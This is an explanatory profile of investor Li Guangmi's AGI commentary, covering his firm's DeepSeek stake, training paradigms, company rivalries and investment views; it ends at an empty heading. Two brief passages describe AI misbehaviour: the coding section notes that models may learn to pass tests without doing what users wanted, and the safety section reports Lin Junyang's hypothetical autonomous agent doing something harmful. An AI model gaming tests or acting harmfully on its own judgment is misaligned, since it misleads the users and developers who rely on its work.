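# Li Guangmi's public commentary on AGI in podcasts and at conferences

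## Who Li Guangmi is and where he speaks in public

Li Guangmi (李广密) is a Chinese technology investor who founded Shixiang (拾象), a Beijing investment firm, and is its chief executive. He comments publicly on progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, although speakers set that threshold differently. He does so mostly in very long podcast interviews, where the host calls him Guangmi, and sometimes at conferences.

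### Shixiang and what it owns

Li joined the technology and media team of Sequoia China, the venture firm now called HongShan, after graduating in 2015, and founded Shixiang in late 2019. These dates come from F4 Fund's *Shixiang Capital*, a machine-written profile from September 2026 that is more useful for an overview of the firm than as evidence for specific details.

Shixiang buys stakes in private companies that are already large, whereas conventional venture firms back founders at the start. It buys either in new funding rounds or from existing shareholders. According to F4 Fund, it also runs a "long-only" fund of about $500 million, which buys shares and doesn't bet on prices falling. Its clients are Chinese internet companies and entrepreneurs who want to own part of the global technology industry. The firm invests under four themes: AGI laboratories, robotics, AI for science, and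 software built around AI agents. All four reflect the belief that machine intelligence is the most important variable in the present technology cycle. Li therefore has a commercial interest in rapid AI progress in general, separate from his interest in any one company.

Overseas Unicorn (海外独角兽) is Shixiang's open research publication, with nearly 200 long reports and a companion podcast. The firm bases its investments on its own research, so the publication and the fund draw on the same work.

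F4 Fund credits Shixiang with investing more than $1 billion in over twenty private companies but names only four: ByteDance, which owns TikTok and trains its own large models; the rocket company SpaceX; the games company Epic Games; and DeepSeek, the Hangzhou model developer. F4 Fund's profile also gives a figure of $600 billion, which is the value of the companies themselves, not of Shixiang's shares in them. Well over a dozen holdings have not been publicly named, so a listener cannot assume that Li has no money in a company just because it is missing from the list. Li has discussed a model portfolio of AGI companies that includes Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, but F4 Fund treats this as commentary and leaves Anthropic off its list of holdings.

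Of Shixiang's holdings, DeepSeek is the one that is documented. DeepSeek first took outside money in June 2026, in a round of about 51 billion yuan ($7.5 billion). 新浪网's *Deepseek首轮融资，梁文锋或出资约200亿元* (2026), which relays reporting by the business outlet 36Kr, lists Shixiang as an investor alongside Tencent, the battery maker CATL, NetEase and JD.com. F4 Fund puts Shixiang's share of the round at 1.5 billion yuan. 36Kr's valuation of nearly 400 billion yuan was probably too high. 叶 (2026), in *DeepSeek估值超3200亿元 一纸公告揭开阵容豪华的间接投资人*, estimated 320 to 350 billion from the filings of two listed companies that had invested through another fund.

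A second round, about twice as large, appeared in the company registry in November. The new investors came in through a partnership, and 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, found that a Shixiang fund registered in Tianjin holds 3.3479% of it. The registry data don't show what Shixiang paid, but the other investors' shares allow an estimate. Tencent holds 9.5653% of the partnership and put in about 10 billion yuan, according to market reports collected by 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地*. A fund run by the investment firm Monolith holds 7.174% and put in about 7.5 billion. Either ratio puts the Shixiang fund's investment at about 3.5 billion yuan, or half a billion dollars. Including the first round, the total is about 5 billion yuan for a little under 1% of DeepSeek. This estimate is rough, and much of the money presumably belongs to the fund's own backers, but the position is very large for a firm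 that had invested a little over $1 billion in total before the second round.

The investment is also hard to exit. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek融资中最低调的一笔钱，16.5亿元，来自一桌浙江实业家* reports that, under the terms of the first round, outside investors other than the state AI fund hold their stakes through partnerships managed by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. They have no vote and cannot sell for five years. A person close to the deal told 杨 that first-round investors had priority in the second round, which gives a fund another reason to stay on good terms with the company. Investors do not seem to have gained much inside knowledge, since 杨 also reports that participants received little material about DeepSeek. Listeners should therefore allow for Li's financial interest in anything he says about DeepSeek from the middle of 2026 onward, without assuming that he knows more than others do.

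His best-known appearances came before Shixiang had any disclosed stake in DeepSeek. He moderated the AGI-Next panel in January 2026 and recorded the ninth of his quarterly reports in April. The April recording is a borderline case, because 刘 dates the first news of DeepSeek's fundraising to the same month.

### Zhang Xiaojun's podcast and the quarterly reports

Li airs his views mainly on the interview podcast of Zhang Xiaojun (张小珺), a business journalist who covers Chinese technology companies and their investors, where he is a returning guest. The show, whose Chinese title means roughly "Business Interviews", has run since 29 April 2022 and had reached episode 155 by 21 October 2026, according to Pod Engine's podcast directory page, *张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录*. Interviews last between two and seven hours. The many guests hold a range of views. Those in 2026 included You Kaichao, who works on vLLM,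 an open-source program for running language models, and Zeng Ming, who argued that OpenAI and Anthropic will probably not be the big winners of the AI era.

He returns for a series called the Global Large Model Quarterly Report (全球大模型季报), in which he and Zhang discuss what has changed in large AI models since they last spoke. Despite the name, the reports came out about every four months between the fourth, in September 2024, and the ninth, in April 2026.

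StationLM's *张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录*, another directory page, gives the date and full title of the December 2025 episode, a year-end special, but not its number in the series. If the numbering has no gaps, it is the eighth, and the fifth, sixth and seventh fall in the fifteen months before it. In the title, Li predicts an "AI War", two great alliances, and a third paradigm called online learning. A paradigm here is a general method for making models more capable, and online learning means that a model keeps learning after training, while it is in use.

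The table sets the dated reports beside Li's dated appearances elsewhere.

| Date | Occasion | Title or subject |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Zhang's podcast | Fourth quarterly report |
| June 2025 | HongShan AI Day | Talk on the main line of AGI, with predictions for language models in 2025 |
| 24 December 2025 | Zhang's podcast, episode 127 | Year-end quarterly report: an "AI War", two alliances, online learning as the third paradigm |
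| 10 January 2026 | AGI-Next, Beijing | Panel discussion, with Li as moderator |
| 14 April 2026 | Zhang's podcast, episode 136 | Ninth quarterly report |

It is unclear whether a tenth report followed. The three newest episodes in Pod Engine's listing, from September and October 2026, feature other guests, but well over a dozen other episodes came out between the ninth report and those three.

Li has also given a talk at HongShan, his former employer. F4 Fund lists an undated joint episode of the podcast LinkStart and Overseas Unicorn in which Li and Zhong Kaiqi, who leads AI research at Shixiang, discussed the real problems and opportunities in AI agents.

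Much of what Li says in these conversations is hearsay. He talks to people in the industry and passes on what he has understood, and listeners cannot check what those people told him or how well placed they were to know. This matters less for his predictions about products or companies, which anyone can compare with what happened later, than for his accounts of what researchers at a laboratory privately believe. Those accounts deserve roughly the weight one would give to a well-connected friend.

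A second difficulty is that machine-made summaries of the episodes circulate in place of the recordings, because few people will listen to five hours of Mandarin audio. Zhang's title for the December episode mentions two alliances without naming them, and StationLM's automatic analysis identifies them as coalitions around OpenAI and Google. Li may well have said this, but the wording is the software's, and it would be a mistake to quote it as his. Pod Engine's page has a similar but smaller error, listing Zhang Xiaojun twice as the show's host.

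### The AGI-Next panel

Tsinghua University and Zhipu hosted AGI-Next, a one-day summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026. Zhipu, which trains its own large models, grew out of the university's research and had listed its shares in Hong Kong that month. According to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, convened the meeting and gave the opening keynote. Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, spoke next, followed by Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models. DeepSeek sent nobody because, according to ChinaTalk, its staff were busy finishing a new model.

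The panelists were Tang, Lin, the computer scientist Yang Qiang, and Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, who joined by video link. Three of the four worked for competing companies, one of which was a host of the event, but the speakers were still frank. Tang said in his keynote that China's lead in open models might be hiding a gap with the United States that was still growing.

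Li moderated the panel, so it is weaker evidence of his own opinions than the podcast, where he answers the questions. A moderator may raise a claim because he believes it or because he expects a panelist to refute it. Li's choice of topics shows what he thought was worth an hour of the panelists' time, but readers can safely infer little more about his views unless he states them himself.

An influencer account called Cyber Zen Heart (赛博禅心) released a Chinese transcript of about forty pages, and ChinaTalk translated roughly half of it into English, so speakers may have made remarks that don't appear in the English version.

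### Four technical terms

Li and the people he talks to assume familiarity with certain terms. The AGI-Next keynotes include good examples of most of them.

*Pre-training* is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. It is usually the most expensive stage, so developers test ideas on small models first. Lin said the Qwen team used a model with 1.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) because it could not afford to run every experiment on one with 7 billion.

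Small trials can teach researchers about large models partly because of the *scaling law*, the observation that a model's prediction error falls predictably as computation, data and model size grow. The relation is approximately a power law. If C is the amount of computation, the part of the error that training can remove shrinks in proportion to C^(−b), where b is a small positive number. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore removes about the same fraction of that error, and each further step takes ten times as much computation as the one before. The law describes how well a model predicts text but can't be used to predict when it will be able to do a particular job, and much of the disagreement about AGI is about how the two are related.

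In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries things, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Tang described how Zhipu used this method after releasing its GLM-4.5 model in July 2025. Users soon reported that the model could not write a working version of the game Plants vs. Zombies from a single request; the code was full of bugs. Zhipu then collected a large number of programming environments in which a computer can check whether code works, and used the results as the score. The method suits programming because the check takes little effort and its result is hard to dispute. It is much less obvious how to score a business plan or an essay.

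An *agent* is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code, to carry out a task with many steps instead of only answering a question. At AGI-Next, Yang Zhilin measured progress by the number of tool calls a model could make in one task. Moonshot's Kimi K2 could make two to three hundred.

Pre-training and reinforcement learning are presumably the first two paradigms in Li's count, the ones that online learning would follow as the third.

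## How he thinks AGI will be reached

Li's view of how AGI will be reached has changed about as fast as the industry has. In September 2024 he expected self-play reinforcement learning to take over from pre-training. By December 2025 he was looking to online learning, and in April 2026 he considered coding central. He bases his views mostly on what laboratories are already trying, so he tends to add methods to his list and seldom removes one.

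### Self-play, September 2024

In the fourth quarterly report, on 5 September 2024, Li said that pre-training alone might be reaching a limit and that laboratories were turning to self-play reinforcement learning. In self-play, a system improves by competing with copies of itself or by setting them tasks. The standard example is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go in 2017 given only the rules. The rules determine the winner, so no human has to judge the games, and the opponent is always about as good as the learner. A laboratory that could do the same with language would depend much less on the limited supply of human writing.

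Li weighed this against multimodal models, which learn from images, sound and video as well as text, and against training clusters of 100,000 chips. Multimodal training gives a model more data to learn from. A larger cluster adds computation without changing the method, and the scaling law gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If b is 0.05, close to the value OpenAI researchers estimated in 2020, ten times the computation removes about 11% of the removable error, since 1 − 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.11. The most sensible reading of Li's claim about a limit is that more computation would continue to reduce error, but the improvement would eventually be too small to justify the cost.

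Two speakers at AGI-Next later commented on whether pre-training is enough by itself. Tang Jie argued that a developer could go from 10 to 30 to 100 terabytes of training data, spend one or two billion, and gain very little. Yao Shunyu saw no slowdown in models for business use, and he credited larger pre-training together with further training on real tasks. Both remarks are compatible with the claim that pre-training is not enough by itself, but Yao's is evidence against the stronger claim that pre-training was finished, if that is how Li is read.

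### What o1 and R1 used

OpenAI released its o1 model on 12 September 2024, a week after the episode. Wenxuecity (2024) reported that o1 placed among the top 500 US students in a qualifying exam for the mathematics olympiad, and asked whether self-play reinforcement learning would become the new paradigm. Some Chinese engineers had already decided that it had. *万字长文推演OpenAI o1 self-play RL 技术路线* (曹, 2024), a long reconstruction by an Alibaba engineer, called o1 a self-play model in its first sentence, but he was inferring the method from outside OpenAI.

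OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, doesn't mention self-play. It describes large-scale reinforcement learning that teaches the model to use a chain of thought, writing out intermediate steps before it answers. Results improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question. Sequoia Capital's summary of its interview with three OpenAI researchers who worked on o1 similarly describes a language model that spends more computation while answering, and that begins to backtrack and correct itself when it has the time. OpenAI did not publish how it scored the model's attempts, so the announcement cannot rule out self-play.

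DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model is better evidence because it explains the training. For the first version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek scored mathematics answers by comparing the final result with a known one, and programming answers by running the code against prepared tests. It gave equal weight to a second reward for the answer's format. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. DeepSeek also tried a search method inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero and reported that it failed. A chess position allows a few dozen moves, whereas a model writing text can continue in vastly more ways, and DeepSeek could not train a model to score unfinished answers reliably.

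This is reinforcement learning with checkable answers, which researchers distinguish from self-play. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Guertler and colleagues, 2025) presents self-play as a way to avoid the weaknesses of checkable rewards, which require people to collect the problems and answers and engineers to design a reward for each subject. In self-play, a model instead plays zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, against steadily improving versions of itself.

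Li was therefore right that reinforcement learning came next. His timing was good, though a little less impressive than it looks, because outsiders were already calling the unreleased model "Strawberry". R1 suggests he was wrong about the kind of reinforcement learning, unless "self-play" covers every model that learns from its own attempts, as some Chinese commentators used it. The difference between self-play and checkable rewards matters for what came later, because self-play is supposed to provide an endless supply of tasks, while checkable rewards work only for tasks whose results somebody can check.

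### Online learning, December 2025

Zhang introduced the year-end episode, 张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录's *大模型季报跨年对谈* (2025), as the eighth quarterly report and said that a mood of realism about AGI was returning. Li's later remarks fit her description in one respect, since he described the next big advance as something laboratories were betting on but did not yet have. The machine-made transcript is garbled for long stretches, but his main remarks on online learning are clear enough to follow in Chinese.

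Li said that OpenAI and two labs founded by its former employees, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, had all seen the next paradigm and were betting on it. Silicon Valley mostly calls it continual learning. He described it as a model learning by itself, more efficiently and from less data, and compared it to nuclear fusion.

Online learning would change a model's parameters, also called its weights, as people use it. Today, developers mostly freeze the weights after training. If a user corrects the model, it can use the correction within that conversation because the correction is in the text, but the weights do not change and the next conversation starts from the same place. Memory features partly make up for this by saving notes and adding them to later conversations, but the model only reads the notes and does not learn from them.

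Li thought the new paradigm still needed better infrastructure, including longer context (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and LoRA, a way to adjust a model using less computing power than full retraining. With LoRA, the developer leaves a large table of weights unchanged and trains two thin tables whose product is added to it. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 holds nearly 17 million numbers, while two thin tables of width 8 hold about 65,000 in total, or 0.4% as many. At that size, a company could plausibly keep a separate adjustment for every customer.

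To explain why online learning would matter so much, he compared it to the mobile internet. He said the mobile internet became ten times as large as the PC internet because it absorbed users' preferences from their daily interactions, and that AI that learned online would absorb human intelligence in the same way. Two weeks later, at AGI-Next, Lin Junyang pointed out a difficulty with such comparisons. Recommendation systems had clear measures of success, such as clicks and purchases, but AI now touches so many parts of life that developers have no single measure of whether an interaction went well. Training a model on every conversation requires some way to distinguish good conversations from bad ones.

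Li also estimated how far the older methods had come. In December he put pre-training at 70–80% and reinforcement learning at 30–50%. At AGI-Next he presented the figures as what many people say, and gave 40–50% for reinforcement learning. He probably meant how much of each method's potential the industry had used. The software summary of the December episode presents the first figure as pre-training's share of a model's capability, but the two ranges would then add up to as much as 130%. ChinaTalk notes that the Chinese phrase for the pre-training estimate is a figure of speech, and nobody can check the fraction because nobody knows the total.

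### The panel on self-learning

The AGI-Next panelists discussed the same idea under the names "self-learning" and "autonomous learning". Li asked Yao what a third paradigm might look like, and Yao disputed that it was still in the future. He said people in Silicon Valley all talk about self-learning but mean different things by it. A chatbot can adapt to one person's style, a coding tool can become familiar with one company's documents, and a system could become an expert in a new science as a doctoral student does. He expected each kind of learning to need its own data and reward.

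When Li mentioned that optimists expected the first signals in 2026, Yao said they had come in 2025. His example was Cursor, an AI code editor whose makers retrain its models on fresh user data every few hours. He thought people were unimpressed because Cursor did no pre-training of its own and its models were weaker than OpenAI's. The example does show learning from use on a short cycle, but it falls far short of Li's fusion because the developer still collects the data, runs the training and releases the result, and because users' reactions are unusually easy to read in programming.

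Yao also suggested that success at self-learning would be hard to recognize because there is no agreed test for it. Before o1, people could picture success at reasoning as a model's score on a mathematics test rising from 10 to 80. For self-learning, he wondered whether the sign would be a trading system that makes money or a solution to an open scientific problem. He expected the change to be gradual.

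Lin was more cautious. According to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), he said developers had not yet fully scaled up reinforcement learning and longer context often makes models worse. In his experience, memory features recalled past events without making the model seem any cleverer. He expected the real threshold to be at least a year away. Tang was certain that a new paradigm would emerge in 2026.

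Li then gave his own opinion, which he rarely did that day. Like Tang, he was very optimistic. His reason was that leading model companies increase their computation about tenfold each year, and with more chips and more people, some experiment might suddenly break through. This argument is reasonable when researchers can recognise success, but weaker for self-learning, where Yao's question about what to measure was still open. traeai's *Why AI Progress Suddenly Feels Real*, an outline of an interview with Yann Dubois of OpenAI from the GPT-5.5 period, has a chapter on why continual learning remains unsolved.

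### Coding as the second act, April 2026

By the ninth quarterly report, on 14 April 2026, Li was calling coding the "second act" of AGI, according to summaries of the episode. He had set out much of the reasoning in December, when he compared ChatGPT and coding to the books that Amazon sold in its early years. Books gave Amazon its warehouses, deliveries and customers, and it then added other goods. Li argued that model companies can likewise add one ability after another by adding data. This idea of AGI is more modest than a single breakthrough that makes a model good at everything, and it is the best evidence that he had lowered his expectations.

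Coding suits this approach because a computer can do the scoring. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a program and two pass the tests. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, the average reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Training makes the model more likely to write programs like the two successes, which are 0.75 above the average, and less likely to write programs like the six failures, which are 0.25 below it. Nobody has to write a correct solution for the model to learn from. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing, so developers need many tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. DeepSeek trained R1 with a version of this calculation that also divides each difference by the spread of the rewards.

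Real software work is harder to score. An agent may open files, run programs and make changes for hours before it gets a single score, and that score does not show which step was wrong. Tests can also miss faults, so a model may learn to pass them without doing what the user wanted.

The main uncertainty in Li's argument is whether progress in coding will extend to other fields. According to the outline of the Dubois interview, whether law, medicine and finance can catch up with coding depends on experts and on checkable rewards, so adding data may not be enough. Lin was encouraged by how little labelling reinforcement learning needs. He said that with a set of questions and a bit of training, his team could fix faults that used to take a great deal of data cleaning. He also saw a limit on AI in work that can't be done entirely on a computer. An AI system for drug discovery has to wait for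 laboratory experiments, many of them done by hand, and he expected agents that act in the physical world to take another three to five years.

Coding might also speed up AI research. In ChinaTalk's translation, Yao said that Claude had already written 95% of the code for its own project, and he counted this as a form of self-learning because the model was helping to improve itself. However, the share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much faster the models improve, because a laboratory short of chips could have AI write all its code and still have to wait for its experiments to run.

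At the same event, Li said that agents could already work in the background for three to five hours and do one or two days of human work. He had heard an ambitious expectation from researchers that agents might manage one or two weeks of it during 2026. Yao replied that the obstacle was deployment. From his experience with business customers, he thought that deploying the same model better could bring ten or even a hundred times the return, and he estimated AI's effect on GDP so far at under 1%.

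### Jobs and prices

Li expects AI to compete directly with office workers on price. In the December episode he said that the outcome depended on how capable AI becomes and whether it is cheaper than people, and that AI's cost is essentially the cost of electricity. He was highly confident that existing methods could make models smarter than the great majority of white-collar workers, so this part of his forecast does not depend on online learning. He has also warned about the effect on white-collar jobs and prices. The two are linked because when a machine can do work for the price of electricity, employers will pay less for that work and their customers will pay them less.

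Yao said instead that people who know how to use the tools are replacing people who don't. He thought the most useful thing China could do was teach those who don't know how.

He also gave the example of an employee on a $200,000 salary who has ten tasks a day. A strong model might do eight or nine of them and a weaker one five or six, but the employee doesn't know which ones the model will get right, so they have to spend time monitoring it. As long as someone has to monitor the model, its work costs more than its electricity, and an employer saves less by replacing people than Li's price comparison implies.

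### AI safety

Li says very little in public about AI safety or alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Lin gave him an opportunity to discuss it at AGI-Next, in an answer that ChinaTalk's shortened translation leaves out. People prompt today's models, but Lin imagined one that takes its prompts from its surroundings and decides for itself what to do. He said this raised a problem of "behavioral safety" more serious than unsafe content, because the model might do something harmful, such as throw a bomb into the conference hall. He compared developing such a model to raising a child, who needs values as well as abilities, but still considered self-learning with real agency a necessary next step.

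In the Geopolitechs transcript, Li next asks whether self-improvement or automated AI researchers will bring the first breakthrough in self-learning. He does not ask how a developer would give such a system values, or how anyone would test a model that keeps changing after its release. As a moderator with a list of topics and little time, he may have just moved on. The software summary of the December podcast lists "AI safety and alignment considerations" as a topic, but Li does not discuss them in the legible parts of the transcript.

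## Which companies he expects to win and where he would invest

Between the fifth quarterly report and the ninth, Li changed his mind more than once about which model company was ahead. He first described a contest to become the next Google, then a war in which Google and OpenAI took turns in the lead. By April 2026 he was describing a market led by Anthropic. His advice to investors changed much less. He thinks they should own several of the leading model companies because it is so hard to tell which will win.

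### The "next Google"

In the fifth quarterly report, according to summaries of the episode, Li said that AI products were converging into a single competition to become the "next Google". The companies making chatbots, search engines, browsers and shopping assistants all wanted their product to be the first place people go with a request, even though their businesses still looked different. A company that gets those requests first learns what people want just before they spend money, which is what advertisers pay Google for.

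Li looked at how often people use a product as well as how good the model is, because habit matters a great deal in such a contest. In the December 2025 episode of 张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录, he seems to have put ChatGPT at about 480 million daily users and Google's Gemini at about 90 million. CompoTech Asia's *爆發式增長與生態重塑* (2026) gives Gemini 750 million monthly users in January 2026. If both figures are right, only about one in eight of Gemini's monthly users opened it on a given day, which suggests that Google could reach a huge number of people but most of them had not made a habit of using Gemini.

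Yao Shunyu told the AGI-Next panel that a consumer product's number of daily users often has little to do with how intelligent its model is. Most people use ChatGPT as a better search engine and can't tell when it improves at abstract mathematics. This protects ChatGPT from a rival with a slightly stronger model, but it gives ordinary users little reason to pay more.

Tang Jie objected more directly. In Geopolitechs' transcript, he recalls that Zhipu had expected chat to replace search in 2023, but Google reinvented itself instead. Google may therefore keep its position rather than lose it to a new company.

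### The "AI war"

By December many people were asking whether AI spending was a bubble. Li said it was closer to a war that no large technology company could accept losing. In his view, companies are spending to protect the business they already have, so disappointing profits wouldn't make them stop, as they would in a bubble driven by overestimates of future profits. Google, for example, could rationally lose money on Gemini for years if the alternative were to lose search.

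One of his examples was Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. He said that if Meta released another model that topped the benchmarks, it would only be handing in its homework. It needed a hit product on the scale of ChatGPT to support $120 billion of capital spending in 2026, when it had about $50 billion in cash. (The automatic summary of the episode turns the $120 billion into $1.2 trillion.)

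This argument explains the spending better than it explains who will profit from it. If every company has to match its rivals, most of the benefit may go to customers and suppliers such as chipmakers. Li seems to accept this, since he also said many participants would lose their money.

He expected the lead to keep changing hands, with other companies lining up against whichever of Google or OpenAI was stronger. He also called OpenAI the only company with a chance of challenging Google, which made its finances important to his overall view.

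### How OpenAI could pay for it

Li estimated what OpenAI might earn from subscriptions in 2030. He assumed that 10% of users would subscribe, which he took to be 400 million people, and that each would pay $200 a year:

400 million × $200 = $80 billion a year.

The calculation implies about 4 billion users in total. He thought 400 million subscribers was reasonable because Microsoft Office has 300 to 400 million, although he noted that employers pay for many of those. OpenAI can also show ads to nonsubscribers, and it sells other companies access to its models.

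The estimate depends mostly on the 10%. CompoTech Asia counted about 30 million professional paying users of AI models worldwide in early 2026, or 2–3% of all users. At that rate, 4 billion users would include 80 to 120 million subscribers, who would bring in $16 to $24 billion. The comparison with Office is also generous, because a company buys Office for all its staff partly so that they can open one another's files, and nobody needs a particular chatbot for that reason.

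Even $80 billion a year is small compared with the $1.4 trillion that OpenAI had committed to spend on computing. Li agreed that the commitment was very large, but he did not expect OpenAI to run short of cash in the next two or three years. Zhang suggested that revenue from replacing labour would have to fill the gap. If so, OpenAI's ability to pay its bills depends on whether Li is right that AI will become cheaper than office workers.

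### Anthropic and the new operating system

Two weeks after the December episode, Li opened the AGI-Next panel by talking about Anthropic. In ChinaTalk's translation, he calls it an inspiration for Chinese companies because it had concentrated on businesses, coding and agents instead of trying to do everything. According to summaries, by the ninth quarterly report on 14 April 2026 he thought Anthropic was in the lead because of coding. This is his clearest change of mind, since in December he had seen the main contest as between Google and OpenAI.

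Stock analysts had already noticed the lead he described. *从全球模型巨头的发展历程，思考模型企业的壁垒与空间* (张, 张 and 刘, 2026), a report for the brokerage Guosen Securities dated 7 March, cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic would add more annualized revenue than OpenAI that quarter for the first time. (Annualized revenue is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year.) A later Guosen report (国信证券, 2026), also citing SemiAnalysis, has Anthropic passing OpenAI in April at $30 billion.

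How long the lead will last depends partly on how Anthropic got it. 张 and colleagues credit the technical taste of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who concentrated on programming because he wanted models that were controllable and followed rules. They add that reinforcement learning with checkable answers happened to produce especially large gains in programming. Anthropic could hardly have been sure of that when it chose its direction, so it was lucky as well as well run, and investors shouldn't count on the same luck again. Lin Junyang admired how closely Anthropic works with business customers, which might be a longer-lasting advantage. He said its move into finance had come out of conversations with them.

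In the April episode Li also said that models are becoming a new kind of operating system. An operating system such as Windows opens files, runs programs and divides the hardware among them. In a similar way, an agent reads a user's documents, runs code and calls on other software, so the user may no longer open those programs. Software companies would then have to build for the leading models as they once built for Windows. 国信证券 similarly lists a shift of some value from applications to models among the industry's trends.

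The comparison is weaker when it comes to keeping customers. A company that left Windows had to replace its programs and retrain its staff, but a developer can often change models by editing a few lines of code. 智东西's *21亿元押注世界模型，国家队、金融资本、产业资本同时出手* (2026) reports that daily use of OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, rose from about 2 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) in March 2026 to nearly 7 trillion in July. Some of the growing demand was therefore going through a service that makes it easy to leave any one model. If online learning works, it would help model companies keep customers, because a customer would not want to give up a model that had spent a year learning how the business operates.

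### The investment rule and the portfolio

Li's rule is to invest where the technology improves fastest. According to summaries of his remarks, he points investors to the leading models, computing power, and businesses that benefit as the technology spreads. Computing power fits his war argument best, because chipmakers make money whichever side wins.

An investor who follows Li's rule also has to ask whether a fast-improving company can keep some of the value it creates. Solar panels became better and much cheaper for decades, but many manufacturers went bankrupt because competition forced them to pass the gains on to customers.

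In December he told Zhang that it was best to invest in several model companies, since they take turns in the lead and the technology changes too fast to pick a winner. He said he had thought very highly of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at different times. Zhang also asked about his ideal portfolio, but the machine transcript of his answer is too garbled to establish the percentages. F4 Fund mentions a model portfolio of global AGI companies that Shixiang published as a framework, but gives no weights.

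Buying a basket of companies protects an investor from choosing the wrong one, but not from paying too much for all of them. Kai-Fu Lee (李开复), founder of the Chinese model company 01.AI, explained the problem in an interview published by 网易. He said American laboratories have to persuade investors that the first company to build AGI will lead the world and one day be worth $50 trillion, which would make $50 billion invested today cheap. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI all believe they will be first, he said.

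If an investor puts the same amount into each of four companies and three of them fail, the fourth has to return more than four times the amount invested in it for the basket to make money. That is unlikely if its price already reflected an expected win. A lead that keeps changing, as Li expects, makes it more likely that several companies survive and less likely that any of them becomes a $50 trillion winner.

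### Applications and the room left for startups

Zhu Xiaohu (朱啸虎), an investor at GSR Ventures known for backing the ride-hailing company Didi early, would instead invest in applications, robots and specialised agents in areas that large companies avoid. These businesses need much less capital than a model company. They can also buy whichever model offers the best value, so a price war between model companies would help Zhu's portfolio and hurt Li's.

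At AGI-Next, Li asked Lin whether general-purpose agents were an opportunity for startups or whether model companies would inevitably build good ones. Lin's answer mostly favoured the model companies. He said a startup has a chance if it is better than they are at building a product around a model. Otherwise the model companies have the advantage, because they can retrain the model or use more computing power when they meet a problem.

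Lin thought the most valuable requests for a general agent were the unusual ones, from users who had searched everywhere and found nobody who could help. Li asked whether model companies could also move quickly on those, given their computing power and data. Lin agreed that they could, because reinforcement learning had made faults in a model much easier to fix.

Tang said that if a startup solves a valuable problem by calling another company's model, that company may notice and build the same function in. Many early agents failed because a well-written prompt could do the job without them. He thought speed was the best defence, and gave the example of a startup with a six-month window to meet a real need.

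Yao saw more room for independent products, at least in business software. In consumer products such as ChatGPT and ByteDance's Doubao, he said, one company still develops the model and the product together. Business customers need a very strong model, which few product companies can afford to train, but someone also has to do a lot of work to fit the model to their tasks. Li gave startups compatible advice in December, telling them that general ability was not enough and that they needed data others didn't have.

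The best argument for Li's preference for leading models came from Yao's example of the employee on $200,000, who has to spend more time checking a weaker model's work. Yao said the best model costs $200 a month and a weaker one $50 or $20. Compared with the $20 model, the best one costs an extra $2,160 a year, or about 1% of the salary, so it pays for itself if it saves the employee five minutes a day.

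A modest lead in quality can therefore support a tenfold difference in price, but only while the lead lasts. Yao expected the gap between strong and weaker models to become more important in business. 智东西 wrote in July that general language models were becoming similar and had begun to compete on price. Its article is about fundraising by HiDream.ai, which makes image and video models and has an interest in investors believing this, so the article is not a neutral source.

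What happened to the code editor Cursor gives Zhu some support. Li seems to have valued it at over $10 billion in December. By mid-2026 SpaceX was buying it, as DeepLearning.AI's newsletter reported in *Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* (2026). Shixiang has a disclosed stake in SpaceX. Cursor's early investors presumably did well, although the company was giving up its independence.

Zeng Ming (曾鸣), formerly Alibaba's chief strategy officer, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic will probably not be the big winners of the "native era", judging by a quotation in the title of Zhang's episode of 3 September 2026, as listed on Pod Engine. The "native era" presumably means the period when companies design products around AI from the start. Zeng could be right even if both companies grow for years. Yahoo and AltaVista already had large audiences when Google was founded in 1998, so the "next Google"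 Li refers to may not exist yet.

### Revenue, profit and returns in 2026

In July 2026, 智东西 reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from $9 billion to $49 billion in six months. CompoTech Asia reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $12 billion in 2025, but that figure is too old to compare with Anthropic's. *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model*, the DeepLearning.AI newsletter that reported the Cursor deal, also reports that OpenAI is losing share to Google and Anthropic, which fits Li's April view.

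None of these figures is profit. A model company pays for computing power whenever a customer uses its model, and it has to train the next model before its rivals do. If Li is right that no large company can risk losing the war, much of the new revenue may go into more spending.

OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of computing commitments, though spread over several years, are more than a hundred times that $12 billion. Li may still be right that OpenAI won't run out of cash before 2028, but until its revenue is many times larger, much of the money for these commitments will have to come from investors and lenders.

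Investors can also do badly in a company that succeeds, because their return depends on the price they paid and on how many new shares the company issues later. If a company triples in value but new shares reduce an early investor's stake by 30%, the investment is worth 2.1 times its original value. Someone who bought just before growth slowed might gain nothing.

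## China and the United States

Li regards Chinese AI companies as followers that might become leaders. According to summaries of the September 2024 quarterly report, he said they had trouble both with basic research and with turning research into products. He later said, also according to summaries, that both China and the United States treat AI as a strategic matter. That could help Chinese companies, because a government will pay for strategic research that no investor would fund, but it also hurts them by giving the United States a reason to stop selling China its best chips.

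### What Li's circle made of DeepSeek

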